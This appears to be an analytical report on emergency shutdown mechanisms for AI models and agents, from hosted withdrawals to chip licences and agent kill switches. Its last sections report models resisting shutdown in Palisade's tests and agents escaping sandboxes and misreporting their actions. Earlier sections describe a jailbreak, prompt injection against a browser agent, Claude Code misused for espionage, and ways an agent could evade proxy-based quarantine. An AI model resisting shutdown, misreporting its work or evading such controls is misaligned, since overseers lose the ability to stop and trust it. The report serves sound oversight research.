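At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software behind Grok's account on the social network X. The change accidentally restored old instructions, including instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok began to praise Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI noticed on the morning of 8 July and disabled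 the bot 16 hours after the update went live, which would be about 3 pm. It then removed the old code and restructured the surrounding system.

xAI switched off one of Grok's functions but left the model running. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that users could still talk to Grok privately, although PolitiFact wrote that xAI had taken it offline. Leaving the model running was reasonable, since the faulty code handled posts on X. Rolling back the model would probably not have helped, because xAI traced the fault to the model's instructions.

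Similar trouble had occurred before. In February an xAI employee had changed Grok's system prompt so that it ignored sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users of X spotted the instruction in the prompt, which xAI publishes. Cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, according to PolitiFact. xAI could evidently fix a problem once people had seen it, but its fixes did not prevent the next one.

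xAI published its August framework six weeks after the July episode. Offensive posts would not have met that document's standard of a catastrophic event, and xAI restricted Grok without needing such a clause.

### Account bans in an espionage campaign, September 2025

Anthropic used a narrower brake against hackers it believes worked for the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They broke the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

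Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. Banning each account immediately was better than waiting until it had found them all, but accounts it had not yet found could keep operating. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, so even a few hours' delay could matter.

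The attackers got into a small number of their targets, where Claude harvested passwords, extracted private data and created backdoors (hidden ways back into a system). Banning the accounts stopped the attackers from using Claude through them, but it didn't recover the stolen data, and the victims had to find and close the backdoors themselves. Anthropic's announcement gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell from it how long the attackers worked before anyone noticed.

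### The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Anthropic withdrew both because of a US government order.

The order was a Commerce Department letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence to send either model abroad or provide it to a foreign person anywhere. This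 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional hearing that they didn't have to.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone late that day, while its other models kept running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. Such checks might prevent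 a similar order from cutting off everyone.

The government and Anthropic describe the danger differently. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak, which Amazon researchers had used to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every other model it tested could write the same code.

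If the jailbreak was the whole problem, withdrawing Fable 5 did little good, because people could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but others can check the comparison. The comparison is a weaker answer to the concern in the letter, because a foreign intelligence service might want Fable 5 for abilities that the Amazon report did not cover.

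On 26 June the government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had evaluated the models' current risk of diversion. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, nearly three weeks after withdrawing it. It promised to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services "as quickly as possible" but gave no date.

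By then Anthropic had trained a stricter filter. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When Fable 5 refuses a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. For a problem as specific as this jailbreak, the filter looks like the better brake. But Anthropic and its partners needed about two weeks to review the evidence and respond, while Anthropic had withdrawn the whole model in less than seven hours.

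According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. Governments may not be able to depend on such interventions. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the law has not settled whether a developer "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Limiting a model's initial release leaves less to withdraw later. Washington tried this too when it asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

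### How the problems came to light

The table compares the four cases. Its intervals are calculated from the companies' own dates and times and, for Fable 5, Bloomberg's report of when access ended.

| Case | From release to recognition | From recognition to full effect | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 3 days | About 2 days | The previous version |
| Grok's posts on X | At most 13 hours | At least 3 hours | Private chats with Grok |
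| Espionage accounts | Unknown | About 10 days | Claude for all other users |
| Fable 5 | 3 days until the government's order | Under 7 hours from the order | Anthropic's other models |

Companies can withdraw a hosted model, and they can do it within hours if they are willing to cut everyone off. It is much less clear from these cases that a company would recognise a dangerous model in time. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler were easy to notice, and huge numbers of people saw them. A model that quietly helped a few people build a weapon would draw no complaints, because the only users who knew about it would want the help to continue. Of the four cases, the espionage campaign is the closest to this, and it had already claimed victims when it was discovered.

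Anthropic has since announced a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. In such a case, the countermeasures would begin after the damage had started.

None of the cases tested O'Brien and colleagues' concern about models that thousands of products depend on. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and customers could return to the models they had used the week before. OpenAI's users went back to a version they already knew.

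## Copies a developer cannot switch off, and switches built into chips

All of those withdrawals worked because users' requests went through servers the developer controlled. Even a rollback changes only which version the developer serves, so it does not affect a copy of the weights that someone else runs.

A developer that publishes its weights knows when it is giving up control and can test the model first. It can later delete the file from its own download page, but by then other people will have stored and reposted it. A developer whose weights are stolen may not know who has them, or even that they were taken. Anthropic's 2025 promise to delete weights it could not protect would help only if the company deleted them before they were stolen.

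Anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, so safeguards trained into the model cannot replace a brake. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out of their systems. These measures protect a company from a runaway copy but do not shut the copy down.

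### What open-weight developers offer instead

In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It acknowledged in their model card that attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Sam Altman had postponed the release that July for more safety tests, explaining that nobody can pull weights back once they are out.

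OpenAI therefore checked for dangers before release. Its staff trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking, and reported that even these fell short of the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The test is sensible because it imitates what an attacker would do, but it shows only what people could do with the model in 2025. The copies will still be in use when training methods and tools have improved. If a later test reveals a new danger, OpenAI can only warn people.

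Meta's main brake also comes before release, because its policy is to hold back models that reach its High level. After release, the licence for its Llama models lets Meta terminate the rights of users who break the terms, and those users must then delete their copies. This may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal group. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable copyright permission. Alibaba and Mistral have used the same licence for many of their models, and DeepSeek published R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence.

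Meta and Alibaba also publish filter models, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which can screen requests to a model and its replies. DeepSeek has advised companies building services on its open models to add their own risk controls. These measures help careful operators, but someone who wants dangerous answers will leave the filter out. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. None of these three companies appears in METR's December 2025 count of companies with published safety policies.

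### A chip that needs a licence

Anyone with a copy of a model still needs chips to run it, and few companies design chips powerful enough for the largest models. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes chips that work only while authorized. Axios presents this as the ultimate kill switch, but CNAS first intended it for the more modest purpose of stopping people from using chips they had obtained in breach of US export controls.

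In the CNAS design, every high-performance data-centre chip contains a security module. The module checks that the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) and its other software are genuine and up to date. It can also check for an operating licence, a digital key specific to that chip which the manufacturer or a regulator issues and periodically renews. If the licence lapses or the software is out of date, the module blocks the chip from operating. The software check also protects the scheme itself, because owners have to install fixes for any flaws found.

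*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which each licence covers a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains another licence.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips in unknown locations that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. Permission to compute therefore has to expire by itself. In his design, a chip starts up with an allowance of zero and generates a random number, which its owner passes to the authorising body. That body signs a licence valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The chip verifies the signature, raises its allowance, and uses it up as it computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

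Chip licences are a slow emergency brake. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate users. If the authorising body refused to renew a licence in an emergency, the chip could keep running for days, whereas OpenAI's Control Room is meant to work in seconds. A shorter licence would make the brake faster, but legitimate users would then lose the use of their chips sooner in an outage.

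The licence also covers a chip, not a model. A thief who ran stolen weights on licensed chips rented from a cloud company would pass every check. To stop the thief, the authorising body would have to identify the chips being used, or refuse so many licences that it also stopped a great deal of harmless work. Petrie suggests that a future version could permit computation only for specific weights. That would come much closer to a brake on a stolen model, but he does not develop the idea.

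### What the design still needs

According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the necessary features. An iPhone, for example, uses its chip to block unauthorised apps. But companies do not typically design these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates that add an early form of licence to exported chips, then moving to chips on which tampering leaves permanent traces, and later to chips that resist tampering altogether. Permanent traces may be enough where inspectors can visit. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security.

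To prevent tampering, Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip, with each circuit controlling a simple function that the chip needs to work. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 chip. But Petrie writes that hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace older ones. Until the older chips are replaced, anyone could run a copy on them.

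Every maker of advanced chips would have to take part. If one stayed out, buyers who wanted to avoid licences would switch to it, and the others would lose sales. CNAS thought agreement was feasible because a few allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. It names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as especially important partners for the United States. Axios writes that the countries "with access to these chips" would need to coordinate, but that is a much larger group than CNAS means. CNAS's argument would fail if a country outside its group learned to make comparable chips. CNAS also calls for a way to track who owns data-centre chips, and for inspections where necessary.

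Even with full participation, switches built into chips would not cover small models. CNAS focuses mainly on data-centre chips, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### NVIDIA's refusal

On 5 August 2025, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, publicly rejected such controls, denying to China that it had built them and urging the US not to require them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned the company the previous week over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in its H20 chip, which NVIDIA had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulators also claimed that NVIDIA's chips allowed remote shutdown. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that a US lawmaker had proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and restricting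 their ability to start up.

NVIDIA stated its position in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argues that good security depends on layers of safeguards, so that no single flaw can bring down a system. He says a remote off switch would be such a flaw, and hackers who gained control of it could turn off chips in hospital scanners or air-traffic radar. His historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it made users trust their systems less. Reber accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them.

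Much of Reber's argument does not apply to the CNAS design. He mainly objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, whereas CNAS proposes a licence that buyers would know about and says its design requires no secret monitoring or back doors. The design also focuses on data-centre chips, which would leave out most of the scanners and radar systems on his list.

Reber's point about a single flaw is harder to answer, because a licensing system depends on the keys that sign the licences. Petrie, whose paper appeared a month later and does not address NVIDIA, warns that someone who stole a key could license chips without limit, and someone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. He would require several independent parties to act together to use a key, give different batches of chips different keys, and store backups in several places. These precautions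 would make a disaster less likely, but the design is still only a proposal. Reber's objection therefore looks like a better reason to test such a system thoroughly before relying on it than to never build one.

In an article carried by CNAS (2024), Tim Fist of the think tank supports chip controls by comparing them to the network of seismometers that detects underground nuclear tests, without which countries could not enforce limits on testing. The comparison suits chips that report how people use them better than chips that someone can turn off, since a seismometer cannot stop a test.

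NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in refusing, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could disable. Supporters of licensing face the same reluctance, and not only from China. In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to push back against talk of an American technology "kill switch", according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. His instruction followed White House restrictions on foreign access to some AI models.

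### Knowing where a chip is

The Chinese complaint and the American proposal both combined location checks with the power to stop a chip, but a chip can have one without the other. In one type of location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

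rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal in favour of such controls, says that timing checks need little preparation because advanced chips already have the necessary functions. Other mechanisms may take years of research to implement securely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also treats location and licensing as separate features, both of which firmware updates could add. It expects such measures to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and does not claim that they would be perfectly secure.

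A location check alone does not stop a chip from running. Officials can use it to find out that a chip sold to a company in one country has turned up in another, and they can then investigate or refuse the buyer further exports. The check becomes a brake only if the chip's operation depends on the result, for example if the authorising body renews licences only for chips in permitted places.

### NVIDIA Sentry

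On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA launched a different kind of hardware control. Despite its headline, Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes the system as a safety net rather than a universal off switch. NVIDIA (2026) wrote in its launch post that it introduced the system because agents at several leading laboratories had broken out of their test environments and some had misreported what they did.

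The system has two layers. OpenShell, an open-source program, runs each agent in a sandbox and allows it only the files, networks and tools that the operator has approved. Sentry monitors the agent from a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles the server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's design, this unit sits on the agent's only path to its model. The agent runs on a different processor, so it should not be able to switch Sentry off even if it escapes the sandbox and takes over the server.

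In a later post, NVIDIA (2026) explains how Sentry works. One component intercepts the agent's traffic, decrypts it and checks each request against the operator's rules. Another inspects the memory of the environment where the agent runs for signs that someone has altered its software. AI models can also read the traffic for signs that the agent is drifting from its task. If Sentry finds a violation, it can block the agent's access or cut off its communications. NVIDIA says this takes milliseconds.

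That speed matters only if Sentry recognises the violation. The retailer's agent that refunded everyone who complained would have had permission to use the system it used, so a rule about access would not have stopped it. Hardwareluxx's German article *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* leaves open whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour, which depends on how the operator writes the rules and how well the monitoring works. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details at launch about how the containment works, and noted that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers.

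Quarantine cuts off one agent while the chips keep running the model for everyone else, whereas a lapsed chip licence stops all work on that chip, harmful or not. A data-centre operator chooses to install Sentry and writes its rules, so Sentry is consistent with NVIDIA's 2025 position, and Hardwareluxx points out that the controls are not part of the graphics chip. But someone running stolen weights would have no reason to install Sentry, while a chip licence would bind even owners who never agreed to it.

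## Stopping an agent at work for a customer

Most businesses that use agents subscribe to one or build one on a platform, and it works in their email, customer records and accounts. These businesses don't run a data centre and can't install anything like NVIDIA's Sentry. If the agent goes wrong, the business can tell it to stop, end the program that runs it, or take away the credentials and network connections it needs.

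### Three ways to stop an agent

One way to stop an agent is to send it a message telling it to stop. The agent's program passes the message to the model, and the work ends only if the model ends the task instead of requesting another action. This is the only method that depends on the model's obedience. It can also be slow, because the model may not receive the message until the current step finishes.

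Ending the process means shutting down the program that carries out the model's actions, which works regardless of what the model replies. Many stop buttons do this, although a user may think of them as a quick way to send the model a message. This method requires control over the machine and stops only the program that is shut down. If the agent has already started a second program or handed part of the job to another agent, that work continues.

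An agent logs in to other systems with passwords, access keys or tokens, which are digital passes that usually expire after a set time. If an administrator cancels these, the agent can keep running, but the other systems reject its requests. Okta, which sells login software to companies, offers a kill switch for agents that never triggers automatically. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but one it already holds may work until it expires, unless the system that receives it checks for cancellation.

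According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. The article recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. It also recommends running the drill on teams of agents, since some may carry on after one stops. The drill doesn't rely on the agent's reply, which makes it a good test, because an agent can report that it has stopped while a job it started is still running.

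### What 30 agents offered at the end of 2025

The broadest survey of stop controls, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 agents available on 31 December 2025. The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates and kept those that met three sets of criteria. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals over several steps, change things in the outside world and handle loosely worded instructions. It also had to be significant, for example by drawing at least 10,000 searches or coming from a company worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be a general-purpose product the public could use without programming. This left out companies' internal agents and those built for a single field, such as law.

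The 30 agents are twelve chat applications with tools, five agents that operate a browser or a device, and thirteen platforms on which businesses build agents for routine work. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The researchers relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behave. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

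Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that run on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. The other six are in neither group, and some of them may hardly need a stop button, because a few chat assistants carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message.

These figures count published descriptions of stop buttons, so they may include buttons that fail and miss working ones that companies never described. Because so few companies replied, an omission could easily have gone uncorrected. Even so, a business buying an agent that acts unattended would normally expect the manual to explain how to stop it.

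Some of the documented controls are also crude. On platforms for businesses, the customer can sometimes only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A company with one faulty agent and twenty good ones may hesitate to do either, leaving the faulty agent running.

A user also has to see that something is wrong. Ten of the 30 agents show a detailed record of their actions along with the model's reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve have no usage monitoring or only notify the user when they reach a limit. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

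Developers disclose even less about safety. Eight of the fields cover safety, testing and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries for the 30 agents are blank. The business platforms lack 66% of this information, the browser agents 60% and the chat applications 44%. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. For 25 of the agents, the developer has published no results from its own safety tests. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, says that developers have published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the thirteen agents that work at the highest levels of autonomy.

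Tests of the underlying model don't fill this gap, because whether an agent stops depends on its tools, its permissions and the program around the model. The same model may stop promptly in one product and carry on in another.

### ChatGPT agent and its rivals

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and fill in forms for a user, was among the better documented products of 2025. OpenAI published its own system card for the agent, a report on the product's risks and how the company tested for them. The agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, using a browser and a command line with limited network access. It asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as paying, and it has a "watch mode" in which the user oversees critical actions as they happen.

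If an agent needs approval to make a purchase, the purchase doesn't happen while the user is asleep, as it would if the user were relying on a stop button. Approval is therefore the safer brake for any step that is hard to reverse, but it works only for steps the designers thought to include, and a user who sees many requests may start to approve them without reading. In Staufer and colleagues' survey, three coding agents ask before editing files or running commands, while four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

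Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, had neither protection in the form that ChatGPT agent did. According to Staufer and colleagues, Comet works on its own after a user sends a request, and the user cannot easily intervene or steer it until it finishes. They do not list Comet among the four agents without a documented stop, so a user may be able to abandon a task but not correct it. Security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, so it could end up acting for an attacker while the user could not easily intervene.

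HubSpot's Breeze lets companies build agents for sales and customer service. By default an agent's actions need approval, but a company can set an agent to start automatically when a record changes, and it can then work in the background without approval. Breeze has no documented stop control, so this looks like the worst combination of the three, but its agents mostly work on a company's own databases and have little reach outside it, which reduces the risk.

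Websites can also stop an agent by refusing to serve it. ChatGPT agent makes this easy by attaching a digital signature to each request, which lets a website confirm where the request came from. None of the other 29 agents did this. Six of them send requests that look like those of an ordinary Chrome browser, so a website that wants to block them will struggle to tell them from people. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

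Vendors also use the name "kill switch" for much smaller features. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes one that detects when a badly configured trigger makes an agent process the same record repeatedly, and stops the repeats. Its main purpose is to save customers from paying for useless work. It would not stop an agent that harmed a single record once.

### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

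MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells software that connects companies' systems. Its Agent Kill Switch is one of the more ambitious products for stopping agents, but it did not exist in 2025. MuleSoft's *Agent Fabric Release Notes* (2026) list it under 31 August 2026.

MuleSoft says in its announcement that an operator can halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole customer account. A soft stop lets the agent finish work in progress, while a hard stop cuts off its traffic at once. Staff can trigger either from the product's console or from their usual chat program, such as Slack. Each stop leaves a tamper-evident record of who ordered it and what it affected. A "Restore" command brings the agent back. MuleSoft argues in a later post that this makes people less afraid to act on a suspicion, since a false alarm causes only a few seconds of downtime. That seems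 right, and such fear is a weakness of cruder controls.

The product's customers route their agents' requests through "model proxies", programs that forward each request to a model and return the reply. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, MuleSoft's technical documentation, describes two policies that customers can apply to a proxy. One checks for leaked personal data, attempts to gain extra permissions, and prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden commands. Customers can add their own rules, but the policy detects nothing if they choose no rules. The other policy is the kill switch, which refuses requests from any agent that staff have quarantined, much as OpenAI's Control Room refuses requests from a stopped research job.

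According to MuleSoft's documentation, quarantine blocks an agent at every model proxy that uses the kill switch policy, and the customer has to apply that policy to each proxy in turn. In the later post, MuleSoft makes the broader claim that quarantine blocks the agent at every model proxy simultaneously. The feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves. The documented steps are for quarantining one agent. The block relies on an exact match with the identity in the agent's token, so two agents that shared an identity would presumably stop together.

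MuleSoft says that a stop also revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its credentials, and that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". Axios repeated that sentence as the company's own claim, and MuleSoft's announcement includes no test results to support it. The claim is plausible for an agent that can reach a model only through the proxies, since the block is then outside the machine where the agent works. The stop would fail if the agent had its own key to a model provider, or a small model on the same machine. MuleSoft released a companion feature that reduces the first risk by keeping such keys in a separate vault, where agents use them without seeing them.

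A person has to order the stop. MuleSoft's documentation says that nothing goes into quarantine until someone has reviewed it, and the company argued in an August post that a person should make the decision. Waiting for a person can delay the stop. By default, the software waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and the same problem, so an alert that someone misses on a Saturday may go unanswered for some time. For its own agents, OpenAI aims instead for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports. The better choice for a customer depends on how much damage a false alarm would do.

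The switch also works only on agents the company knows about, because an unregistered agent has no identity to block. MuleSoft cites a survey of 306 heads of information security in which fewer than half could identify every agent running in their organisation. MuleSoft sells a tool for finding agents, so it has an interest in the figure.

### The British advice on cutting an agent off

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, published interim advice on agents after several of that summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026 and says formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments where agents have a lot of independence.

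According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC tells organisations they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. It adds that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict its network access and interrupt its communication with the servers that run the model.

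The first cut keeps the agent from reaching other systems, and the second leaves its program without further instructions. An organisation that makes both cuts doesn't need to find every process the agent has started, which is very useful when several agents are working together or nobody is sure what the agent has done. Cutting connections also leaves the machine running, so investigators can examine it.

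Most of the advice concerns preparation, because how well these cuts work depends on how the agent's access was set up. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of people and other systems. If an agent uses an employee's login, nobody can cancel the agent's access without locking out the employee. Each agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and its credentials should expire as soon as practical. If an agent's token lasts ten minutes, the agent loses access within ten minutes even if the person cancelling it overlooks something.

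The NCSC also recommends that organisations block all network connections by default and permit only those the agent needs. Its scale has four levels, from unrestricted access at the bottom to no outside access at the top, where the model runs locally. An organisation near the top has few connections left to cut in an emergency. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the servers that run the model separate where possible, which should make it easier to cut one off without disturbing the rest.

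The NCSC warns that an agent may find and exploit weaknesses in these barriers, so it recommends several layers and regular checks. It also suggests running new agents only during office hours at first, when people are there to intervene, and adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible because an agent can act faster than a person can read. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, which covers earlier advice from the NCSC and its counterparts in four allied countries, lists that difference in speed among the reasons problems are hard to spot.

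### Whether a model stops when told

Cutting connections would matter less if agents reliably stopped on request. In 2025, Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether they do. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which questions common arguments about shutdown, the philosopher David Thorstad calls this work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive assessment so far.

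The researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems, and each model ran a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer more problems.

With no instruction about how to treat a shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when they added that the instruction took priority over all others.

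Thorstad does not find the high initial rates surprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. On this view, the test measured how models handle conflicting instructions and gave little evidence about whether they resist human control. The results for o3 and GPT-5 fit this view well, since one added sentence almost eliminated the behaviour. Grok 4's results fit it less well. The model was told to accept shutdown even if that meant not completing the task, which is hard to misunderstand, yet it disregarded this instruction in two runs out of three.

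Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed up on the objection in 2025 by giving models still clearer instructions. Thorstad reports that when they told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more on hearing this, so the result is good evidence that no such drive affected those runs. Thorstad doesn't say whether Grok 4 was one of the three.

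He also objects to drawing large conclusions from Palisade's tests because no model could do significant harm in them, the researchers used only one kind of task, and one of the thirteen models caused most of the trouble. He concludes that the tests are far from showing that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. That conclusion is fair, but a business with a runaway agent needs to know whether typing "stop" will work. The replies to Palisade are less reassuring on that point, because they show that obedience depended heavily on wording, and a worried employee will not have tested the wording beforehand. Even a 2% rate would mean about one failure in fifty, if it carried over to real work, which nobody has established. Developers have also replaced all three of the most resistant models since, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

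### Training a model to accept a stop

Developers can try to train a model to obey more reliably. Reinforcement learning may cause part of the problem, because a model rewarded only for finishing tasks is not taught when to leave one unfinished. A natural remedy is to reward it for stopping safely as well, both when someone tells it to stop and when it cannot complete the task with its permissions.

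The exact aim of such training is harder to state. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose work Thorstad examines, sets three requirements. An agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, it should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves that these requirements conflict under certain assumptions. An agent that cares only about outcomes will try to prevent the pressing if it expects a better outcome from running, and will try to cause it if it expects a better outcome from being off. Such an agent leaves the button alone only if it is indifferent between the two, and making an agent both indifferent and good at its job is difficult.

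The proof assumes that the agent doesn't mind whether it has tampered with the button, as long as the outcome is the same. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but its preference changes once its owner asks. If a model can learn preferences that depend on a request in the same way, it can want to finish its work and still stop when told. Whether training produces such preferences reliably, including in situations unlike those in training, is an empirical question that Thornley's theorem doesn't settle.

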